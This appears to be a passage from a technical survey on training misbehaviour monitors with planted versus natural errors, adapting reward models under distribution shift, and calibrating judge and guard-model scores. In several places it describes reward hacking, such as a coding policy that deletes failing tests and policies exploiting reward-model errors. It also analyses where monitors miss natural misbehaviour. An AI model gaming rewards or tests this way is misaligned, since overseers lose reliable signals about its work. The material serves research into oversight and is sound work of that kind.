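| Both sets mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% |
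| Planted bugs, balanced, then planted bugs in realistic proportions | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| Planted bugs, balanced, then real bugs in realistic proportions | 64.8% | 13.7% |

The detector trained only on balanced planted bugs found 119 real bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms. After a second training stage with real bugs, it found 46 and raised about 25 false alarms. It had become more cautious, but also better at distinguishing bugs from correct code, since its average precision across all thresholds was three to four times as high. There were too few real bugs to train on alone, and mixing them into the much larger planted set diluted them.

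McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used bugs planted by hand to train CriticGPT, a language model that writes critiques of code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors edited subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as a code reviewer would. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the edited code, and these rankings supplied the reward for RLHF.

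The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural bugs that a human rater had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. This gap doesn't measure distribution shift, because the natural bugs were also easier for people to find. Including only bugs that a rater had noticed biased the natural set in the same way a first filter would.

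McAleese and colleagues found a clearer sign of shift in the critic, which had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Even so, in automated evaluations, critics trained only on unedited code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that labels were the reason, since contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. Planted examples can therefore be more useful than natural ones if their labels are more reliable.

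They also trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the editing left no obvious trace. Larger ones did better, but they may have been detecting the bugs rather than traces of editing.

A monitor trained on planted errors can also help find naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

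### Planted and natural hallucinations

CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on planted or natural hallucinations and tested each probe on both. The natural ones came from Llama-2-13B's own responses. To make the planted ones, people edited human-written news summaries, or the researchers changed the source information so that a human-written response no longer matched it. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector:

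| Trained on | Tested on | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Planted | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Planted | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Natural | Planted | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Random guessing, tuned for F1 | Natural | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

For restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on planted hallucinations detected new planted ones almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on natural ones. The planted and natural training sets were the same size for this task, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap. The news results are harder to interpret because the planted set was smaller and its annotators followed different instructions.

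Two newer studies report better transfer. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors planted in scientific peer reviews, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews from another conference. Its best detector caught all 20 genuine hallucinations, but it also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews. With about 252 false alarms, only 7% of its alarms were correct. Because the test included only 20 hallucinations, the detector's true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the formula given earlier.

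*HalluPeer* also tested its detectors on errors planted by two language models that hadn't supplied the training data. The scores changed little, so the detectors weren't relying on one model's style. They could still have relied on traces that all planted errors share.

*HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector for false details in restored images. On planted errors, its AUROC was 0.91 for details that contradicted the original measurement and 0.77 for those that didn't. On the outputs of real restoration models, its AUROC was 0.73.

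Making planted errors look realistic may not be enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small language models to notice mistakes in worked solutions. One solution in five contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The researchers then compared recognition of new planted errors with recognition of errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions:

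| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Model's own type of error recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

For multiplication, the program that planted errors could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly, so missing error types can't explain most of the drop. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. A planted error lands at a random step, often one the model would have got right, so it conflicts with the model's own calculation. A natural error occurs where that calculation goes wrong, so the model is less likely to reject it. A monitor built on the policy could have the same weakness, while a separate model that is better at the task might not.

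### What to train on and what to keep for testing

For training, a reasonable order of preference is:

1. Natural misbehaviour by the current policy.
2. Misbehaviour that the policy produces in situations designed to provoke it, with no instruction to misbehave.
3. Errors planted in the policy's own outputs, together with harmless edits.
4. Misbehaviour that the policy produces on instruction, together with outputs from equally unusual harmless instructions.
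5. Another model's misbehaviour, together with its harmless outputs.
6. Bad text appended by hand, together with harmless text added in the same way.

None of these studies compares all six on one policy, so the order of the last four is a judgement based on their false cues. The quantity and variety of training examples can matter more than this order. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, for example, worked on agents' own actions even though most of their training data was off-policy. A developer with a few hundred natural cases can train on substitutes first and then finish with natural cases in realistic proportions, as He and colleagues did.

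Before training, the developer should set aside natural cases for testing, preferably ones that the first filter didn't find. *OptArgus* (2026), which detects errors in AI-written optimisation models, keeps a natural test set separate from its clean and planted ones, partly because a real output can contain several interacting errors. If there are only a few dozen natural cases, the developer can divide them into five groups and train five times, each time testing on the group left out. Cases from the same incident should stay in the same group.

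A developer can look for a gap by running the monitor on planted and natural cases at the same threshold. If it catches 95% of planted cases but only 18 of 30 natural ones, its true catch rate on natural cases is probably between 41% and 77%, so 30 natural cases are enough to detect a gap this large. Detecting a drop from 95% to 90% would take about 430 cases of each kind. The planted cases need to be about as difficult as the natural ones, or the comparison will have the same flaw as the comparison between CriticGPT's two sets of bugs.

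Some checks on a monitor don't require natural examples of misbehaviour. The developer can make harmless edits to ordinary outputs and see whether the monitor flags the edited versions more often than the originals, which would suggest that it detects editing. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing a detector with naive classifiers that use simple features of the training set. If a classifier that uses only length or token probabilities separates the planted cases almost as well as the monitor does, high accuracy on those cases is not evidence that the monitor has learned the behaviour.

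## Adapting a reward model without new labels

Retraining a reward model in rounds takes new labels each round. A developer who can't afford them still has the old labelled pairs, as many unlabelled answers from the current policy as they want to sample, and the probability that each version of the policy assigns to any answer. Importance weighting uses those probabilities to set how much each old pair counts. Domain-invariant training uses the unlabelled answers to change the features the reward model relies on. Other methods generate labels for the new answers.

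### Weighting the old pairs

If the current policy writes an answer twice as often as the original policy did, importance weighting counts that answer twice. For any loss,

average loss on current outputs = average of (w × loss) on old outputs

where w is an output's probability now divided by its probability when the data were collected. The probability of a labelled pair has four parts:

P(pair) = P(prompt) × π(a) × π(b) × P(labeller prefers a to b)

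Here π(a) and π(b) are the probabilities that the policy writes each answer. If the prompts and people's preferences haven't changed, their terms cancel in the ratio. As Ackermann and colleagues show, this leaves

w = [π_now(a) / π_old(a)] × [π_now(b) / π_old(b)]

The developer can calculate w without a labeller by running both versions of the policy over the old answers and adding up the tokens' log probabilities under each version.

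The earlier example of a straight-line reward model shows how this can help. Suppose the first policy writes summaries of lengths 1, 2 and 3 30% of the time each and lengths 4, 5 and 6 about 3.3% of the time each, and a later policy reverses these proportions. Each long summary then gets a weight of 9 and each short one a weight of 1/9. (The example learns from known quality, so the weights apply to single summaries instead of pairs.)

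| Length | True quality | Line fitted with equal weights | Line fitted with importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7.18 | 6.09 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.26 | 4.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 7.34 | 1.92 |

With equal weights, the line rises slightly with length, so it ranks the long summaries in the wrong order. With importance weights, it ranks them correctly but is less accurate at length 4.

If the first policy had never written a long summary, the weights would require division by zero. Language models avoid this in theory because they give every answer some probability. In practice, a data set of a few hundred thousand pairs won't include answers that the first policy wrote once in a trillion times, and no weight can make up for a missing pair.

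### Why the weights explode

An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so the weight is too. Suppose both answers in a pair have 50 tokens, and each token is about 1.65 times as probable under the current policy as under the old one. The log ratio is 0.5 per token and 50 for the pair, which gives a weight of e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. A pair with a log ratio of −50 has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²². The second pair would have almost no effect on a reward model trained on both.

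Reinforcement learning quickly produces large importance ratios. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* links importance weighting to the exponential tilting described earlier, in which an answer's weight is proportional to exp(score / β). With β at 0.05, the value in most of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a score 2.5 points higher multiplies the weight by e^50. The answers that the reward model scores highest get the largest weights. This helps in principle because overrated answers do the most harm, but it leaves very few pairs to learn from.

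*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes the usual measure of this loss, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

A thousand pairs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 1,000. If one pair has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

Longer answers reduce the effective size of the data set much further. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.05. For pairs of 50-token summaries, the 278,496 pairs that Ackermann and colleagues collected would have an effective size of about 2,100 pairs, roughly the number at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to do better than guessing. For pairs of 100-token answers, the effective size would be 16 pairs.

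*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured effective sample size while training Qwen3-1.7B, with weights on single tokens in policy updates rather than on pairs in a reward model's training data. The effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size once the average log ratio reached −0.15 per token. If the log ratios had been normally distributed, this would not have happened until the average reached −0.35. It happened earlier because the change was concentrated in a small share of the tokens, which gave those tokens unusually large weights.

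Ackermann and colleagues prove that importance weighting finds the best parameters for the current policy as the number of labels grows without limit, whereas ordinary training generally doesn't. However, their upper bound on the error with finite data is proportional to the largest weight. Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so if the largest weight doubles, the developer needs four times as many labels for the same guarantee.

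### Flattened and relative weights

Developers can accept some bias in return for steadier weights. Flattening raises every weight to a power η between 0 and 1. An η of 1 keeps the full weights, and an η of 0 makes them all equal, as in ordinary training. Relative weights mix the current policy into the denominator:

relative weight = P_now / (α × P_old + (1 − α) × P_now)

This can never exceed 1 / (1 − α), so the limit is 10 when α is 0.9. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used both methods, with an α of 0.9 and an η of 0.001:

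| Log ratio of the pair | Full weight | Flattened weight | Relative weight, then flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.051 | 1.002 |

Flattening alone reduces the enormous weight from the example to about 1.05, and the two methods together reduce it to 1.002. A pair that has become far less likely, with a log ratio of −200, still keeps 82% of its weight. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that an exponent this small roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. But for a pair of 106-token answers, the geometric mean requires an exponent of about 0.005, so the weights they use are flatter than the geometric mean would make them.

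### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues call their full method off-policy corrected reward modeling. It works in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs with equal weights.
2. Run reinforcement learning for 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate new weights for the old pairs under the resulting policy.
4. Retrain the reward model on those pairs with the new weights.
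5. Continue reinforcement learning, measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

Each further round repeats steps 3 to 5. At every switch, the developer also resets the optimiser and the value function, a network that predicts the expected reward. Ideally the developer would retrain the reward model after every policy update, but that would take too much compute.

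The main experiment trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the trained model's summaries against reference summaries. Training with a fixed reward model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gave a win rate of 62.9%. The corrected method reached 71.4% with two rounds and 73.6% with three. These win rates are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points. PPO and the three-round method generated the same number of training samples, but retraining the reward model increased the running time from 549 to 653 minutes.

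The method also did better than PPO in the other comparisons, most of which used one seed. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, three rounds raised the win rate on summaries from 80.5% to 89.6%. On chatbot prompts, the gains were only about three points. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the labels and the judgments, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, so the result doesn't depend on one gold model.

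### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

The method changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately on the summarisation task, with a single seed:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the optimiser and value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

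With three rounds, moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full method gained. That leaves 4.2 points for everything else, including the weights. With two rounds, only 1.1 points are left. Results varied so much between seeds in the main experiment that a single run can't show that even the 4.2-point difference is real.

The remaining points may not come from the weights either. Retraining alone could help, because a second reward model trained on the same pairs may make different mistakes, and the policy would no longer benefit from exploiting the first one's. The researchers don't report a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which they would have needed to separate these effects. With the exponent they used, the weights in the full method were nearly equal.

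Testing other exponents doesn't settle the question. With two rounds and no relative weighting, the win rate was 74.3% for an η of 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03. All four beat PPO's 64.4%, but the win rate doesn't rise or fall steadily as the weights become less flat. The dip at 0.003 is about as large as the 4.2 points in question.

The best evidence that the weights help comes from a small experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, in which a policy picks points on a plane. With full weights, the policy came close to the best possible one after three rounds. But each output was only two numbers, so the weights didn't become extremely large the way they do for text. For language models, the results support the method as a whole, but the weights could contribute anywhere from nothing to a few points.

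Moving the KL reference does more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also tried lower values of β with ordinary PPO, which helped but didn't match the full method. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) later offered an explanation. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong, because true quality seldom changes so abruptly. A policy at a sharp peak in the reward is therefore likely to be exploiting an error. In the paper's experiments, moving the reference led the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate.

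They then penalised sharpness directly:

objective = average score − γ × (length of the policy gradient)²

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the paper's experiments, this penalty did better than a KL penalty, and it requires neither labels nor a new reward model. However, the theory assumes continuous outputs and doesn't rule out flat errors. For example, a reward model that overrates all confident answers by the same amount creates no sharp peak for the policy to avoid.

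### Features that hide the source of an output

Importance weighting can't use the policy's new outputs, because they have no labels. DIAL, a method from Wu and Choudhury's *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), does use them. It aims to train a reward model whose internal features don't reveal whether an output came from the labelled data or the new data. A rule learned from the labelled outputs should then apply to the new ones.

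DIAL adds two small networks to a language model, and both read its features. The first is a reward head, which learns from the labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The second is a critic, which learns to make this difference as large as possible:

difference = average critic score on labelled outputs − average critic score on new outputs

A penalty limits how quickly the critic's score can change between similar inputs. Under this limit, the largest gap the critic can produce between its average scores on the two sets of features approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the features in one set must move to match the other. After each critic update, training adjusts the language model's features to shrink this distance, while the reward head continues to learn from the labels. Unlike an importance weight, the distance is still defined when the two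 sets don't overlap.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with Gemma 2B on four kinds of transfer. The last column shows a reward model trained on labels for the new data:

| Labelled data → new data | Labelled data only | DIAL | Labels for the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites → original internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
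| 10 safety examples → full safety data set | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Essay fragments → whole essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The second row is closest to the problem of clean training data. DIAL recovered a little over half of the accuracy that labels on the original posts would have added. For essays, where the new texts were much longer and more complex, it recovered only about 14% of the gap. A simpler method, which also trained the model to generate the preferred answers, did slightly better by this measure (0.562).

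They also used DIAL during reinforcement learning, on prompts that a policy should either answer or refuse. After each pass through the prompts, they sampled new answers from the policy and adapted the reward model to them. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. They didn't compare DIAL with collecting new labels in this test.

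Training a reward model's features to be indistinguishable between old and new outputs can also remove information about quality. Suppose half of the old policy's answers are correct and 80% of the current policy's are, and the features perfectly separate correct from incorrect old answers. Half of the old answers then have "incorrect" features, so half of the new answers must have them too for the two sets to match. Only 20% of the new answers are wrong, so at least 30% of them would be correct but have "incorrect" features. This minimum rises as the current policy improves.

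The features can also match in the wrong way. Wu and Choudhury describe a task in which the reward model picks the odd one out from a list of foods. If each labelled list contains four fruits and a vegetable, the rule "not a fruit" always works. If each new list contains four vegetables and a fruit, the reward model could align the features of the two sets and still follow that rule, which would now always pick a vegetable instead of the fruit. They suggest using more varied new data to prevent this.

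Under the theory behind DIAL, the error on new data is at most the error on labelled data plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of outputs. But DIAL reduces the distance between the outputs' features, not between the outputs themselves, so a small feature distance doesn't guarantee that the reward model ranks new answers correctly.

### Invented labels

An earlier method, Reward Learning on Policy, creates preference pairs from the policy's answers. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way. They then sample ten answers to each prompt and group those with the same meaning, using a language model to check whether two answers imply each other. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, its highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and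 a random answer from another group becomes the rejected one. They retrain the reward model on the human labels and these new pairs, then train a new policy from the original fine-tuned model.

For example, if six of ten answers give Canberra as the capital of Australia and three give Sydney, the invented label will favour Canberra. It will favour Sydney if the policy usually gives that answer.

Lang and colleagues compared the resulting policies with PPO, using win rates against an older OpenAI model:

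| Test | PPO | Invented labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, AI judges | 46.8% | 50.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, human judges | 55.1% | 57.4% |
| LLMBar | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| Vicuna | 57.5% | 62.5% |

These gains are small given how few prompts the tests use. AlpacaFarm has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The five-point gain on Vicuna amounts to four of its 80 prompts.

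Only 59% of the invented labels agreed with the AI annotator that supplied the reference labels, compared with 55% when the researchers kept prompts without a clear largest group. If the errors were random, Wilson and colleagues' formula for noisy labels implies that having 41% of the labels wrong would leave only 18% of the expected update. But the errors may not be random. The preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the labels could teach the reward model to favour longer answers.

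The agreement rule also excludes many open-ended prompts. It accepted a request for synonyms but rejected a request for a five-word sentence about the writer's day, because good answers to the second request don't all mean the same thing. Creative and subjective prompts therefore get few invented labels, even though reward models are most needed for prompts with no answer key.

A second version of the method generates no labels. It treats two answers to the same prompt as two views of the same information and trains the reward model's features to keep what the answers share. This raised the AlpacaFarm win rate with AI judges to 49.1%. But a reward model has to distinguish between the two answers, and this training discourages features that differ between them. Only the human preference pairs counteract this effect.

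Invented labels did worse in Ackermann and colleagues' 2025 comparison:

| Policy and task | PPO | Invented labels | Corrected reward model, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 ± 2.7% | 57.1 ± 9.7% | 73.6 ± 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

They did worse than PPO in three of the four cases, and in the case with three seeds their results varied much more. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and, on summaries, trained it on 200,000 samples, compared with 300,000 for PPO.

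*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the reward model at every training step. The reward model takes the policy's hidden states (its internal activations) as input along with the text. For each prompt, it treats the answers it scores highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected ones, and trains only a small part of its network on them. The method raised the win rate on a chat benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0% and on summaries by 6.3%, compared with the same reinforcement learning algorithm without it.

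The hidden states give the reward model new information about how the policy has changed, but the labels give it no new information about what people prefer. If the reward model already scores an answer with invented citations above an honest one, training on that pair widens the difference in scores. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studies a related setting, in which a model rewards its own answers. It finds that training this way is less stable and less effective than training on verified answers, and attributes this to systematic bias in the rewards. Combining the judgements of several policies removed much of the disadvantage, but only to the extent that those policies don't share the same bias.

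### When the developer still needs labels

Each method replaces labels with an assumption:

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The old pairs include the kinds of answer the current policy writes, preferences haven't changed, and the original policy's probabilities are known |
| Domain-invariant training | The same features indicate quality in both data sets, and matching the sets pairs good answers with good ones |
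| Invented labels | The policy's most common answer, or the reward model's favourite, is usually the better one |

Importance weighting requires known probabilities, so it doesn't work for answers written by people or by other companies' models whose probabilities aren't available.

All three assumptions can fail when the policy finds a new loophole. In the earlier example of a coding policy that deletes failing tests, importance weighting can't help because none of the old pairs contains a deleted test. Domain-invariant training may give the policy's answers the same features as programs that pass without deleting tests, since both end with no failing tests. If most of the policy's answers delete the test, they form the largest group, and the invented label favours them. A person who reads one of these answers can supply the information that all three methods lack.

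New labels are also necessary when the correct labels themselves have changed, because every method here continues to learn from the old ones.

Even when the assumptions seem reasonable, a developer needs some labels to find out whether an adapted reward model is better than the original. Comparing the two models takes fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of either. Both can score the same new pairs from the current policy, and people label only the pairs that the two rank differently, because the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 15% of pairs and the adapted one is right on two-thirds of those, its accuracy is five points higher. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 470 pairs, of which people label about 70. Labelling errors would raise these numbers.

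## Calibrating scores and setting alarm thresholds

A developer can correct some errors without retraining the scorer. Suppose a judge, a model that estimates whether an answer is correct, gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.9, but only 700 of them are correct. The developer can then treat a score of 0.9 as a 70% chance of being correct. This is called recalibration, and model output statistics (MOS) does much the same for a weather model's output. Recalibration needs fewer labels than retraining because it usually estimates only one or two numbers. It matters when someone treats a score as a probability or compares it with a fixed threshold.

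### Two measures of calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups outputs with similar scores into bins and compares each bin's average score with what happened:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |average score − observed frequency|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't:

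Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers:

| Score | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 300 (75%) | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 220 (55%) | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 0 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08, and the Brier score is 0.216.

Overall, 56% of the answers are correct. A judge that gave every answer a score of 0.56 would have an ECE of zero, because all the answers would fall in one bin where the average score equals the observed frequency. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald et al., 2025) warns that binned measures can make a useless scorer look good in this way. The Brier score is less vulnerable to this problem. It is 0.246 for the constant guess, which is worse than the real judge's 0.216.

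For a group of answers with the same score s, of which a share f are correct, the Brier score is

(s − f)² + f × (1 − f)

Recalibration can remove the first term by replacing s with f. The second term is small only if the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and recalibration can't change how well it does so. In the example, perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score only from 0.216 to 0.206.

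ECE is also too high in small samples. If a bin holds ten answers with a score of 0.5 and the judge is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency will still differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average.

### Three ways to rescale a score

The common methods fit a curve from old scores to new ones on a set of labelled outputs. Two of them work with the log odds of a score, which are zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it:

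logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

temperature scaling: new score = sigmoid(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: new score = sigmoid(a × logit(s) + b)

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which helps if a scorer is overconfident in both directions. Platt scaling can also move all the scores up or down by changing the offset b. Both methods choose the parameter values that make the observed labels most probable.

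For example, suppose a developer has labels for 200 outputs. A monitor gave 100 of them a score of 0.9, and 70 of those were bad. It gave the other 100 a score of 0.2, and 10 of those were bad. With only two distinct scores, a Platt fit can match both frequencies exactly:

a × logit(0.9) + b = logit(0.7), or 2.197a + b = 0.847

a × logit(0.2) + b = logit(0.1), or −1.386a + b = −2.197

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3.583a = 3.044, so a is 0.85 and b is −1.02. The fit also applies to scores that weren't in the sample, so a score of 0.5 becomes sigmoid(−1.02), or 0.27. With many distinct scores, the curve wouldn't pass through every observed frequency, and a computer would search for the a and b that fit best.

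Temperature scaling does worse on these data because the monitor's scores are too high at both ends. The best temperature, about 1.5, lowers 0.9 to 0.81 but raises 0.2 to 0.28, which is further from the correct value of 0.10.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the new score never falls as the old one rises. It sorts the outputs by score and merges neighbouring groups whose observed frequencies fall as the score rises. If four equal-sized groups have frequencies of 10%, 30%, 20% and 80%, the middle two become one group at 25%. The method can fit any rising curve, but it needs more labels because it estimates many values instead of one or two.

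### Wrong rankings stay wrong

Suppose a monitor scores a student's question about an old data breach 0.7 and a disguised request for attack code 0.2. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope can change these scores but not their order, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack request will also flag the student's question. More generally, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a strictly increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties between scores but never reverses their order.

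For the same reason, best-of-n sampling picks the same answer before and after recalibration. Recalibration does affect reinforcement learning, because the size of an update depends on the differences between scores.

A calibration curve can change the ranking if it takes a second input. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) includes a version that also uses response length, so a long answer and a short one with the same raw score can receive different calibrated scores. This helps only with biases the developer has thought to include.

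Differences in wording are harder to correct. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example from a guard model, a monitor that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which would count as unsafe at a threshold of 0.5. No rescaling can give these two refusals the same score without also merging every score in between. Pinneri and Louizos retrained guard models to score paraphrases of a response alike, which required no labels and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 40%.

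Recalibration also can't help an operator find errors that the scorer makes with high confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) tested satellite image classifiers that could decline to classify an image when their confidence was low. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the classifiers declined almost no images. Temperature scaling didn't counteract the loss of calibration. Cascades that send only mid-range scores for a second check also miss high-confidence errors.

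### Where the calibration labels come from

A calibration curve, like a scorer, is fitted to a particular set of outputs and may be inaccurate on others. In 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Most were overconfident, and the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on responses was 11.4%.

Their calibration also varied with which model had written the response. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, another open model. Llama-Guard may have been better calibrated on Llama 2's responses because its developers trained it on responses from Llama checkpoints, but Llama-Guard 3 had a higher ECE on Llama 2's responses (27.4%) than on Qwen's (17.1%). Each figure comes from between 33 and 69 responses spread over 15 bins, so chance alone would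 produce a sizeable ECE.

Liu and colleagues also compared two sources of labels for temperature scaling. One was XSTest, a set of 450 prompts without responses. The other was 100 examples from the training half of the dataset they used for testing. The table shows the ECE on responses:

| Guard model | Original | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
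| Llama-Guard | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

The temperature from XSTest worsened calibration for two of the three models. The 100 similar examples helped all three, but removed only about a fifth of the error. Platt scaling, which Liu and colleagues didn't test, might have removed more, because the errors were mostly in one direction. For example, Llama-Guard missed 67% of the harmful responses in this dataset and flagged less than 1% of the harmless ones.

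Afrin and Shihab's 2026 audit is larger. In its main part, eight small language models judged answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight tasks, including mathematics, summarising and coding. Each judge wrote a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that an answer was correct. For every pair of tasks, Afrin and Shihab fitted each method on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from the other. They also fitted temperature and Platt scaling on 16 labels from the test task itself:

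| Method | Source of labels | Average change in Brier score | Cases in which it did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | The seven other tasks together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 labels from the test task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 labels from the test task | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels of the right kind helped more than 24 of the wrong kind. Temperature scaling also did better than Platt scaling, probably because Platt scaling's two parameters are harder to estimate from so few labels.

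The best recalibration lowered the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, but scoring every answer 0.5 would have given 0.25. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from pulling overconfident scores towards the middle.

Recalibrating on a different task was riskier for stronger judges, whose original scores were better. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score by 0.052, while recalibrating with 16 labels from the test task lowered it by the same amount. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only one judge of that strength was tested.

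Afrin and Shihab repeated the audit with answers from Llama-3.2-1B and again found that 16 labels from the test task worked best. But they didn't fit a curve on one model's answers and apply it to the other's, so the audit can't show how well calibration holds when the policy changes rather than the task.

A similar share of correct answers in the old and new data may be a poor reason to keep the old curve. The difference in shares had a correlation of 0.25 with the harm from Platt scaling, and only 0.09 on the second set of answers. Calibration can also fail when the share doesn't change. Suppose half of all answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and the scores are perfectly calibrated, so 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct. If these two rates swap on a new task, half of all answers are still correct, but the calibration error is now 0.5.

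Unlabelled outputs don't solve the problem either. Suppose every new answer looks the same to the judge, and the true frequency is either 25% or 75%. The developer sees the same scores in both cases, so any estimate they choose will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. A guarantee about new outputs therefore requires either labels or an assumption about what has stayed the same.

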